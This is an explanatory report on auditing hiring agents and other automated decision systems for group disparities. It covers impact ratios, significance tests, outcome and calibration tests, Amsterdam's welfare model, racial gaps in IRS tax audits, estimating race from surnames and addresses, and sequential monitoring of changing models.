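When all applicants use AI, the choice of tool seems to matter only modestly. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had 11 models write cover letters for 500 pairings of a candidate and a job, and nine of them score the results from 1 to 10. When the evaluators saw only the letter, the most favoured writing model gained 0.45 points on average and the least favoured lost 0.53. The largest gain shrank to 0.12 when they also saw the CV. In the worst combination, strong candidates used a small model that runs on a laptop and weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. This pushed about two of the 25 strong candidates out of the top half, in addition to about two that random variation in the scores would have displaced anyway.

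Much of the preference came from style, especially how closely a letter matched the wording of the job advert. Pagan and colleagues expect the disadvantage to fall mainly on poorer applicants, who can't pay for the better models, although free versions of commercial chatbots may narrow that gap. They also point out that income does not correspond neatly to race or sex.

A preference for AI-written text creates a demographic disparity only if groups differ in how often they use AI or in which tools they use. None of these studies measured such differences, but an invented example illustrates their effect. Suppose an employer shortlists 20% of people who write their own applications and 32% of those who use its preferred model, a gap equal to the largest advantage in the simulations by Xu and colleagues. If 80% of group A and 40% of group B use that model and the rest write their own, the selection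 rates are 29.6% and 24.8%, and the impact ratio is 0.84. That satisfies the four-fifths rule, even with a strong preference and a twofold difference in use. However, one further selection step with a ratio of 0.9 would lower the overall ratio to 0.75, which fails the rule.

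## Measuring disparities in the decisions actually made

An outcome audit compares the decisions that different groups actually received, whether agents, people or both made them. The auditor defines the decision, the pool of people considered for it and the groups to compare. The auditor then calculates each group's selection rate, tests whether chance could explain any gap, and examines whether legitimate factors explain it. The arithmetic is easy, but a different choice at any step can change the audit's conclusion.

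### Choosing what to count

The audit needs one outcome with a clear yes or no for each person, such as whether the agent shortlisted them. Under the Uniform Guidelines (EEOC, 2024), an employer first checks the whole selection process for a job, then examines its parts if the whole shows adverse impact. For an agent, the whole process runs from the people its search could have found to the people it put forward, so an audit that starts with the search results leaves out everyone the search missed.

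Galdón-Clavell found nobody aged 55 or over in the Barcelona records, although this age group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. A group that never enters the candidate pool has no selection rate, so an impact ratio cannot reveal its absence. The audit detected the gap because it also compared the pool with official labour statistics. The measured disparity also depends on the period, since the gender gap in shortlisting fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022.

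Pooling different jobs can hide a disparity. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and statistical models recommended some of them based on the results. Across all jobs, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But among individual positions with enough data, 10.6% had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants that chance was unlikely to explain. These positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. The researchers compare this with a system that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, which could still have equal rates overall.

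Pooling can also create a gap that doesn't exist in any single job. If women apply more often than men for the most competitive jobs, their overall selection rate will be lower even if each job has the same selection rate for men and women.

The pymetrics data follow applicants across employers, so they also contain real evidence on the monocultures that earlier studies simulated. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation every time, more than independent decisions would produce. In an earlier experiment that sent invented CVs to 108 large US companies, repeated rejection was no more common than it would be if the companies decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of the pymetrics applicants' quality, so some of those who got only negative recommendations may have been poor candidates.

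Broad groups can conceal differences among their members, but narrower groups have fewer people, which makes their results less certain. In Barcelona, overall outcomes for men and women were statistically indistinguishable, but women aged 46 to 55 had an impact ratio of 0.77. The ratio for non-binary candidates was 0.295, but it is based on only 285 records. Measuring these disparities requires knowing each person's group. The Uniform Guidelines require US employers to keep selection records by race, sex and ethnicity, though the National Law Review reports that the EEOC has proposed ending the requirement.

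### When the ratio and the significance test disagree

An impact ratio describes the size of a gap but takes no account of how many decisions lie behind it. Auditors therefore add a significance test, which asks how often a process that treated both groups alike would produce a gap this large by luck. The usual version for two selection rates is

$$z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

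Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the selection rates of the two groups, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are their sizes, and $\bar{s}$ is the selection rate of both groups combined. The denominator is the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce, and $z$ is the observed gap divided by it. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if $z$ is at least 1.96 or at most −1.96, which chance alone would produce about 5% of the time.

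The ratio and the test can give opposite answers, as two invented audits show.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule | $z$ | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small audit | 40 of 200 (20%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 0.75 | Fails | 1.3 | No |
| Large audit | 4,000 of 20,000 (20%) | 3,700 of 20,000 (18.5%) | 0.925 | Passes | 3.8 | Yes |

The small audit fails the four-fifths rule, but its figures are compatible with anything from a 12-point advantage for group A to a 2-point advantage for group B. The large audit passes, but there is almost certainly a real gap of 0.7 to 2.3 points. Under the EEOC text, a smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

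The agent that invited 80 of 400 men and 45 of 300 women also fails the rule, but $z$ is only 1.7. An employer could truthfully call that gap "not statistically significant", and a careless reader might take this to mean that the agent is fair. Whether the audit could have detected a real bias depends on its power, the probability that it finds a gap of a given size if one exists. For two groups of equal size, the number of people $n$ needed in each is roughly

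$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[s_1(1-s_1) + s_2(1-s_2)]}{(s_1 - s_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 is the significance threshold, and the 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%. To detect the difference between true rates of 20% and 15%, an auditor needs about 900 people per group. With 200 per group, the power is about 26%, so the auditor would miss the bias about three times in four.

Few single vacancies attract that many applicants. The Guidelines suggest adding evidence from a longer period or from use of the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere, but combining data from different jobs can hide gaps in individual jobs, as in the pymetrics data. A reasonable compromise is to measure the gap within each job and average the results, although gaps in opposite directions will still cancel out.

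With large samples, a significance test can detect gaps that the four-fifths rule misses. Every step in the three-step chain passed the four-fifths rule, but a significance test would have detected the gap each time, with $z$ at 6.3 for the search, 4.4 for the contacts and 3.0 for the screening.

Testing many positions produces false alarms. The pymetrics data had enough Black applicants to test 772 positions, and if none had a real gap, about 39 would show a statistically significant one by chance. Without any correction, 17.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants. The 10.6% figure reflects a standard correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions to 5%. It may still be slightly high, because the researchers compared each group with the one that did best in that position, and chance partly determines which group that is. However,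 the same method found adverse impact against white applicants in only 0.5% of positions.

The formula for $z$ also assumes that the decisions are independent. In the Barcelona records, one person can appear many times, so 1,000 entries may hold less information than entries for 1,000 different people.

### Comparing people with similar qualifications

Once chance is an unlikely explanation, the auditor asks whether the groups differ in something that legitimately matters. The usual method is regression, which estimates the gap between people who are alike on other recorded factors. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways it goes wrong.

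An analysis that leaves out a relevant factor can show discrimination where there is none. Suppose a payroll job really requires a certificate that more men than women hold. An auditor whose data do not record certificates will see women rejected more often than equally experienced men, and may wrongly conclude that the agent discriminates.

The opposite mistake is to include a factor that causes the unfairness. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women, all equally able to do the job, apply to an agent that marks people down for career breaks.

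| | Men invited | Women invited |
|---|---|---|
| No career break | 225 of 900 (25%) | 150 of 600 (25%) |
| Career break | 5 of 100 (5%) | 20 of 400 (5%) |
| Everyone | 230 of 1,000 (23%) | 170 of 1,000 (17%) |

Overall, women have an impact ratio of 0.74. Among people with the same career history the ratio is exactly 1, so an auditor who controls for career breaks will report no disparity. The calculation is correct, but the auditor has assumed that a break is a good reason to reject someone, which is the point in dispute.

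Jung and colleagues take an example from the legal scholar Ian Ayres. In *Griggs*, the case about the power company's diploma requirement, a regression that controlled for diplomas would probably have shown a smaller racial gap, even though the Supreme Court was deciding whether the company could require diplomas at all. Similarly, redlining was the refusal of mortgages in minority neighbourhoods, so an analysis that controlled for neighbourhood would find no discrimination.

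Their solution is to let a factor count only as far as it predicts the outcome that the decision-maker legitimately cares about. The auditor first uses everything on file, including group membership, to estimate each person's chance of success, $\mu$. The next step is to compare the decisions for people with the same $\mu$:

$$\Pr(a = 1 \mid c, \mu) = \operatorname{logit}^{-1}\big(\theta_c + g(\mu)\big)$$

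The left side is the probability of a favourable decision ($a = 1$) for a person in group $c$ with estimated chance $\mu$. The function $g$ is a curve fitted to the data that describes how decisions depend on $\mu$. The number $\theta_c$ is the gap that remains between group $c$ and a reference group, whose $\theta$ is zero, after adjusting for $\mu$. The function $\operatorname{logit}^{-1}$ converts the sum from log-odds (the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$ for a probability $p$) into a probability. In the career-break example everybody has the same $\mu$, so the adjustment removes none of the gap, and women's $\theta$ is about −0.38, the full difference in log-odds between 17% and 23%. If breaks did predict somewhat worse work, the adjustment would remove only the part of the gap which that difference explained. Finally, the auditor calculates how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to influence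 the results to overturn them.

Jung and colleagues applied this method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York. At the same estimated risk of carrying a weapon, officers searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people. A regression that controlled for every available factor considerably understated these gaps.

The method depends on a clear and trustworthy measure of success. A search either finds a weapon or does not. For a payroll manager, the best available measure may be a supervisor's rating, which can also be biased and exists only for people the employer hired.

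### Judging a decision by what happened next

If qualifications are hard to measure, the auditor can look at how the people who were selected performed afterwards. The economist Gary Becker proposed this method, called the outcome test, for lending. If Black borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers do, the bank seems to have lent only to exceptionally reliable Black applicants, which suggests that it held them to a higher standard. Similarly, if the women a hiring agent selects perform better than the men, the agent may have held women to a higher standard.

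The test has a well-known flaw called inframarginality. A higher bar affects people close to it, but the test compares averages over everyone who cleared it. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example in which police search any driver with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Searches then succeed 75% of the time for white drivers and 50% of the time for Black drivers. By this test, the police appear to search Black drivers on weaker suspicion, although the bar is 10% for everyone.

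Comparing search rates as well doesn't always help. In another of their examples, police search 71% of group A and find contraband in 39% of those searches, against 64% and 44% for group B. Group A appears to face the lower bar on both measures. These figures fit a bar of 30% for group A and 35% for group B, but they fit bars of 30% and 25% equally well, which would mean the police treat group B more harshly. Simoiu and colleagues developed a statistical model that estimates the bars directly. Applying it to 4.5 million North Carolina traffic stops, they found that inframarginality can make the outcome test misleading in practice. Jung and colleagues object that the model's estimates depend partly on its assumptions.

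In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) proved when comparisons of selection rates and of performance among those selected can be trusted together. Suppose an employer selects women less often than men, and the selected women perform better. Women must then face a higher bar. With the same or a lower bar, the employer would select women at least as often as men if they were the stronger group of applicants, and the selected women would perform no better than the selected men if they were the weaker group.

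The argument requires one group to be consistently "stronger". As the estimated chance of success rises, the share of women among applicants with that chance must either always rise or always fall. The example with two possible sets of bars violates this condition because group B's chances are much more spread out, with more people at both extremes. Gaebler and Goel found that the condition held approximately in data on lending, law school admissions, bail and police searches, though they had to estimate the chances from incomplete records. When they applied their combined test to 2.8 million police stops in California, they found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people. The combined test is attractive for hiring agents because it needs no data on how rejected applicants would have performed. If the two comparisons give conflicting results, the test is inconclusive.

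### Error rates and calibration

Auditors also compare how often a system is wrong about each group. Take a system that flags benefit applications for investigation. Four quantities describe how it treats a group:

- the base rate $p$ is the share of the group's applications that really contain a serious error;
- the positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged applications that contain one;
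- the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of correct applications that the system flags anyway;
- the false negative rate, FNR, is the share of faulty applications that it misses.

Several of these measures could reasonably be equal across groups in a fair system. Equal PPV, or predictive parity, means that a flag is equally reliable for every group. The outcome test also compares PPV. Equal FPR means that a correct application has the same chance of being needlessly investigated in every group, and equal FNR means that a faulty one has the same chance of being missed. Calibration applies to scores instead of flags. It requires, for example, that about 70% of the applications with a score of 70% are faulty in each group.

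These requirements conflict when base rates differ. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the relation

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

It follows from counting. The table shows two groups of 1,000 applications with the same PPV of 0.8 and the same FNR of 0.2.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate $p$ | 0.5 | 0.3 |
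| Faulty applications | 500 | 300 |
| Faulty and flagged (80% of them) | 400 | 240 |
| Correct but flagged (a fifth of all flags) | 100 | 60 |
| Correct applications | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 60/700 = 0.086 |

An honest applicant in group A is more than twice as likely to face an investigation as one in the other group, although a flag is equally reliable for both groups and the system misses the same share of faulty applications in each. Making the false positive rates equal would make one of the other two measures unequal.

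The dispute that prompted this work concerned COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people as high risk nearly twice as often as white people. The company behind the tool replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both sides could be right, because the recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Even if high-risk ratings were equally accurate for both groups (equal PPV) and the tool missed the same share of reoffenders in each (equal FNR), those base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The tool also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders, which widened the difference.

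Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores for the two groups' positive cases (here, people who reoffend), and equal average scores for their negative cases. Scores can meet all three only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and can approximately meet them only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to scores from any source, so replacing an agent with a human panel would not avoid the conflict.

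The theorems do not justify every gap between groups, because they take the base rates as given, and a recorded base rate can itself reflect bias. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, that group's recorded reoffending rate will be higher. In hiring, many of these measures cannot be calculated from outcomes alone, because nobody knows how many rejected applicants would have done well.

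### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam carried out most of these steps on Smart Check, which selected welfare applications for investigation. Smart Check was a conventional predictive model, not an AI agent. It calculated a risk score from 15 fixed characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and flagged every application that scored above a threshold. It did not use gender or nationality, and the city tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations, reports that the city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, which may have passed on the caseworkers' biases to it.

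The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022. Investigators checked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which analysed totals supplied by the city.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
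|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation (FPR) | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (1 − PPV) | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

The direction of the bias depends on the measure. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones deserved investigation. With different base rates, no imperfect model could have equalised every measure. But investigators decided which applications deserved investigation, and the city acknowledged that this labelling was partly subjective.

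The city chose to equalise the second measure, so that the burden of wrongful investigations would fall evenly across groups. The choice is defensible because an investigation can involve bank statements, interviews and home visits. To do this, the city reweighted the training data. Among past cases that deserved investigation, it gave more weight to applicants with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western nationalities. It did the reverse among cases that did not deserve investigation. Before the reweighting, the model wrongly flagged non-Western applicants almost twice as often as Western ones. Afterwards, the shares wrongly flagged were nearly equal in the two groups.

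The change also widened the gap in the last row of the table and increased the disadvantage of full-time parents, who were already more likely to be wrongly flagged. The theorems rule out perfect equality on all the measures at once, but a more accurate model could narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore slightly overstates the case when it calls such a trade-off between measures mathematically guaranteed.

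Before the pilot, the City of Amsterdam stated in the Dutch public register of algorithms that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics. When the city used the model on live applications from June to August 2023, the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, but was no better at finding the applications that deserved investigation. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023.

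Nobody has explained the reversal. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, because more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. That would explain why the model flagged too many people, but not why the bias changed direction.

Chance may have contributed to the gap between men and women. According to the Pulitzer Center, the pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. If half came from women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a 22% higher rate would mean 18.3% of the women were wrongly flagged, and $z$ would be about 1.8, just short of significance. With rates of 20% for men and 24.4% for women, $z$ would be about 2.1, which is significant. The published accounts give no significance test for the pilot, so the reversal between men and women is less certain than the reported figures suggest.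 The city still had reason to stop, because it could not show that the model was fair, and the model had failed to reduce the number of investigations.

The published accounts also disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot. If they did not, as Lighthouse Reports states, the city could not compare the new bias with human decisions from the same months. It did have the earlier comparison, in which caseworkers, too, had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. After the pilot, the city returned the screening to caseworkers.

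## Auditing with incomplete records

Amsterdam could audit Smart Check because it had a complete list of applications, knew each applicant's nationality and decided for itself when to change the model. An employer that delegates hiring to an agent may not know who belongs to which group, the agent may search a database without recording whom it left out, and the supplier may update the model at any time.

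### Estimating group membership from names and addresses

US lenders generally may not ask people who apply for a credit card or a car loan about their race, yet they must show that they do not discriminate by race. Regulators have therefore estimated it with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname and address with census data. For the probability that someone is Black ($B$) and not non-Black ($N$), given the surname $S$ and the place $G$, Bayes' rule gives

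$$\Pr(B \mid S, G) = \frac{\Pr(S \mid B)\Pr(G \mid B)\Pr(B)}{\Pr(S \mid B)\Pr(G \mid B)\Pr(B) + \Pr(S \mid N)\Pr(G \mid N)\Pr(N)}$$

Suppose 12% of the population is Black, so the odds that an unknown person is Black are 12 to 88. If the person's surname is four times as common among Black people as among others, the odds rise to 48 to 88, a probability of 35%. If Black people are also three times as likely as others to live in that person's neighbourhood, the odds become 144 to 88, or 62%. Multiplying assumes that surname and neighbourhood are independent within each racial group, which isn't quite true, since relatives often share a surname and live near each other.

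The auditor must then decide how to count an applicant who is 62% likely to be Black. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) compares two methods. The usual one assigns people to a group if their probability of belonging to it exceeds a cut-off, and leaves out anyone who is below the cut-off for every group. The paper's alternative would count this applicant as 0.62 of a Black applicant and 0.38 of a non-Black one.

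Their invented example has two neighbourhoods with 100 loan applicants each. Group A makes up 70% of the richer neighbourhood and 30% of the poorer one, and group B makes up the rest of each. The table shows the gap in approval rates between A and B, in percentage points, under two lending policies.

| Lending policy | True gap | With a cut-off of 50% | With weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone in the richer area and nobody in the poorer | 40 | 100 | 40 |
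| Approve 70% of A and 80% of B in the richer area, and 20% of A and 30% of B in the poorer | 10 | 46 | 18 |

The cut-off puts everyone in the richer area into group A, including the 30 people from group B whose loans the bank approved. The weights give the correct gap when approval depends only on the neighbourhood, but not when the bank treats neighbours from different groups differently. If the bank favoured group A within each area, the weights would understate the gap.

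Chen and colleagues found the same problem in real data when they compared the estimates with applicants' reported race for about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. Using location alone, the cut-off method overstated the racial gaps and the weighted method understated them. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% made the overstatement worse and left 63% of applicants unclassified. These errors matter in practice because BISG estimates supported a $98 million fine against a car lender. They also matter for the payroll search because the agent filters by distance. An auditor who assigned each candidate to a group by address and cut-off could easily exaggerate the effect of that filter.

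Kallus, Mao and Zhou take a more cautious approach in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019), calculating the full range of gaps that the available data allow. In the second lending policy above, an auditor who knew only each area's approval rate and racial make-up could not tell which group was worse off, because the gap could be anywhere from 94 points in favour of group A to 14 points in favour of group B.

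### Why the US tax authority audited Black taxpayers more often

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study to use such estimates. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a small share of tax returns and does not record taxpayers' race. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues had data on about 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits, and they estimated each taxpayer's race with a version of BISG that also uses first names.

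They then calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways. Weighting each taxpayer by probability gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The other method fitted a straight line to the relationship between the probability of being Black and the audit rate, which gave a gap of 1.34 points. In large samples, the two estimates, $D_p$ and $D_l$, relate to the true gap $D$ as follows:

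$$D_p = D - \frac{E[\operatorname{Cov}(Y, B \mid b)]}{\operatorname{Var}(B)} \qquad D_l = D + \frac{E[\operatorname{Cov}(Y, b \mid B)]}{\operatorname{Var}(b)}$$

$Y$ is whether the IRS audited the return, $B$ is whether the taxpayer is Black, and $b$ is the estimated probability that the taxpayer is Black. The first covariance is positive if, among taxpayers with the same $b$, those who are Black are audited more often. The second is positive if, among taxpayers of the same race, those with a higher $b$ are audited more often. When both are positive, the true gap lies between the two estimates.

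Elzayn and colleagues checked this condition by matching about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina's voter register, which contains self-reported race. Both covariances were positive. The bounds imply that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. They report the same range in the 2025 version, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. The method of Kallus and colleagues, which doesn't require this condition, could not have shown the direction of the gap. An employer could run a similar check if some applicants volunteered their race and those applicants resembled the rest.

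Most of the racial gap in audit rates arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit paid through the tax system to workers on low and middle incomes. Black taxpayers claim this credit more often, but that explained only about a fifth of the gap. Unequal audit rates between Black and other claimants accounted for 70% to 73%. Computers chose most of these audits without any information on race, so disparate treatment is an unlikely explanation.

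To find the cause, the researchers simulated other ways of choosing whom to audit. They used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers, which measured underreported tax even on returns that didn't look suspicious. Ordinary audits can't show this, just as an employer's records can't show how rejected applicants would have performed. The table gives audit rates among credit claimants, with the overall rate held at about 1.45%.

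| Whom the IRS audits | Black claimants | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Its actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest true overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underreporting of all tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest true underreporting of all tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The direction of the gap depends on what the selection program is designed to find. The IRS had designed its main program to find wrongly claimed credits rather than the largest amounts of unpaid tax. Overclaimed credits often result from mistakes about which children a taxpayer may claim, and an estimated 26.6% of Black claimants made such a mistake, compared with 16.3% of other claimants. The largest sums came from undeclared business income, and Black claimants were under-represented among the people who had it.

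Prediction errors seem to have widened the gap. Selection based on perfect knowledge of overclaimed credits would still have produced a gap of 1.08 points, but the simulated predictions produced a gap of 1.75 points and the actual selection 1.96. One possible reason is that birth records more often lacked the father's details for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

Changing the target would make audits more expensive. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income cost about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants, and those claimants would make up 93% of audits instead of 3%. In the simulations, the extra tax would more than cover the extra cost, but the IRS might have to audit fewer people in the short term. Someone who tells an agent to "clear this queue of claims" makes a similar choice when deciding which errors the agent should look for, and can create a disparity without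 giving the agent any information about groups.

In a letter to the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, the IRS (2023) accepted the general findings. It said it would greatly reduce mail audits of certain credits and test two alternative ways of selecting cases, and that it had changed how its risk scores used information about where children live. According to a later letter on the U.S. Treasury website (2024), the IRS had also stopped taking a fixed number of cases from one stream of returns and now picked the most productive ones as they arrived.

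New credit audits in the responsible division fell by 53% in a year, from 183,607 to 86,521, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). This probably narrowed the percentage-point gap between the audit rates of Black claimants and others. But if the IRS had halved both rates, Black claimants would still have been audited at nearly three times the rate of others. TIGTA found that the IRS had no results yet showing whether its changes had reduced the disparity, and no measurable goal for reducing it.

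The IRS's measure of its own success was also a problem. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explains that the IRS counted an audit as having found an error if the taxpayer failed to reply. The IRS's own research suggested that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. Because the IRS used past results in later planning, it could end up selecting people for being hard to reach. GAO's status notes from January 2025 list all six of its recommendations as open. That same month, the new administration put the Treasury's equity team on leave, which probably stalled the work, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Effort to End Racial Bias Threatened by Trump DEI Mandate* (2025).

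### Counting the people a search never found

The IRS had a list of everyone it could have audited, but an agent's log omits the people its search missed, so nobody can calculate the selection rate for the whole process. Suppose an agent's searches for payroll managers return 180 men and 60 women, and it shortlists 5% of each group, nine men and three women. If 600 men and 400 women were qualified, the search found 30% of the men and 15% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.5.

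The auditor doesn't need to know how many qualified people there are, only the proportion of men to women. If $M$ and $W$ are the numbers of qualified men and women, the search's impact ratio for women is

$$\frac{60/W}{180/M} = \frac{60}{180} \times \frac{M}{W}$$

If women make up 40% of the pool, the ratio is 0.5. At 30% it is 0.78, and at 25% it is 1. Because the conclusion is so sensitive to this share, the auditor should report a range. The auditor can estimate the share from labour statistics, as in the Barcelona audit, from a professional register, or from a much broader search of the same database. None of these perfectly matches the group of people who are qualified and would consider the job.

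More detailed logs would reduce the uncertainty. If the employer stores every query, filter and returned profile, including profiles the agent never opened, an auditor can repeat a search without one condition, such as the 20-mile limit, and see whom that condition excluded. This works best on a copy of the database from the time of the search, because people change their profiles. The log won't include people whom the platform ranked below the last result the agent requested, and storing data about people who never applied raises privacy concerns.

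The auditor can also add invented profiles to a test copy of the database and count how many the agent finds. Suppose it finds 62 of 100 profiles with men's names and 48 of 100 otherwise equivalent profiles with women's names. The ratio is 0.77, and the gap is barely significant ($z$ is about 2.0). Because the auditor wrote the profiles, the auditor knows exactly how many there were to find. However, the test detects only the differences the auditor built in. If real women describe payroll work differently from men and the search favours the men's wording, profiles with identical wording won't reveal that bias.

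Sometimes the records include every kind of person but in the wrong proportions. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) corrects for this by giving each record the weight $\rho(x)/\pi(x)$, where $\rho(x)$ is the share of people like $x$ in the population and $\pi(x)$ is their share in the records. If people outside the city make up half of the pool but a tenth of the records, each of their records gets a weight of 5. The correction fails if $\pi(x)$ is zero. If an agent has filtered out everyone with a career break, for example, reweighting the remaining records can't show how it would have treated them.

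### Monitoring a system that changes

Even with complete records, an audit can go out of date when the model changes, so the employer has to keep checking. But repeating a significance test makes a false alarm more likely. If the employer runs a separate test of a fair agent on new data each month, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%.

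The main purpose of the method by Chugg and colleagues is to allow continuous checking without this problem. They imagine a gambler who suspects that the system is unfair and starts with one unit of money. Before each pair of decisions, one from each group, the gambler chooses a stake $\lambda_t$ using only past results. The money $K$ then changes according to

$$K_t = K_{t-1}\,\big(1 + \lambda_t\,(Y_t^0 - Y_t^1)\big)$$

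where $Y_t^0$ and $Y_t^1$ are the decisions for the two people, with 1 for an invitation and 0 for a rejection. With a stake of 0.17, the gambler gains 17% when the agent invites the man and rejects the woman, loses 17% when it does the opposite, and breaks even when it treats them alike. A negative stake bets on bias in the other direction.

If both groups have the same chance of an invitation, no strategy makes money on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the probability of the money ever reaching $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. For an error rate of 5%, the alarm therefore sounds at 20 units. The employer can check after every decision and stop at any time, because the 5% covers the whole period of monitoring.

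If the agent invites 20% of men and 15% of women, a stake of 0.17 is about the best constant choice, and the money typically reaches 20 after roughly 700 pairs. Real monitoring would usually take longer, because the gambler must learn a good stake from the results. A single planned test needs about 900 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the same gap. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the wait.

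Any real difference, however small, eventually triggers the alarm, so Chugg and colleagues include a version that ignores gaps below a chosen size. One could adapt the wager to the four-fifths rule by replacing $Y_t^0 - Y_t^1$ with $0.8\,Y_t^0 - Y_t^1$ and allowing only positive stakes. But with rates of 20% and 15%, the ratio of 0.75 is so close to 0.8 that it would take around 14,000 pairs to raise the alarm, and few employers could wait that long.

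Chugg and colleagues compared the wager with repeated conventional tests on credit, census and insurance data. The conventional tests were occasionally faster when they weren't corrected for repetition, but they produced far too many false alarms. With a correction, they were usually slower than the wager. In one experiment, a fair model made the first 400 decisions before an unfair one replaced it. The wager still detected the change and stayed within its guaranteed error rate, while even the corrected tests sometimes exceeded theirs.

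An alarm does not show which version of the model produced the gap, and the wager may miss a gap that soon closes. Starting a new wager after each known update makes the result easier to interpret, but the wagers must share the 5% chance of a false alarm. For example, the alarm could sound at 40 for the first version, 80 for the second and 160 for the third. Each pair should also come from the same vacancy or type of job, because pooling different jobs can create a false gap.

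An employer with many types of job will want to monitor each one. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) extends the wager to several streams of data, each with its own money. If there are 20 independent streams and an alarm sounds when any stream's money reaches 20, the risk of at least one false alarm could be as high as 64%. A simple solution is to average the money across the streams and sound the alarm when the average reaches 20. If only one of the 20 streams is unfair, its money must then grow to almost 400, which takes about twice as long as reaching 20.

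### Audits that need fewer queries

An outside auditor may have no access to an employer's decisions but be able to send test cases to the model. Each query costs money, and every update may require a new audit. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of queries by choosing the most informative ones. They measure bias as the difference between groups in how well the model ranks cases. For biographies, they measure ranking by how often the model gives a higher nursing score to a nurse than to someone in another occupation.

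BAFA trains small language models to imitate the audited model's answers so far. It searches for the imitations with the largest and smallest possible gaps between the groups. The audited model's gap should lie between these two. BAFA then queries the audited model on the texts where the two imitations disagree most, and repeats the process until the range is narrow enough.

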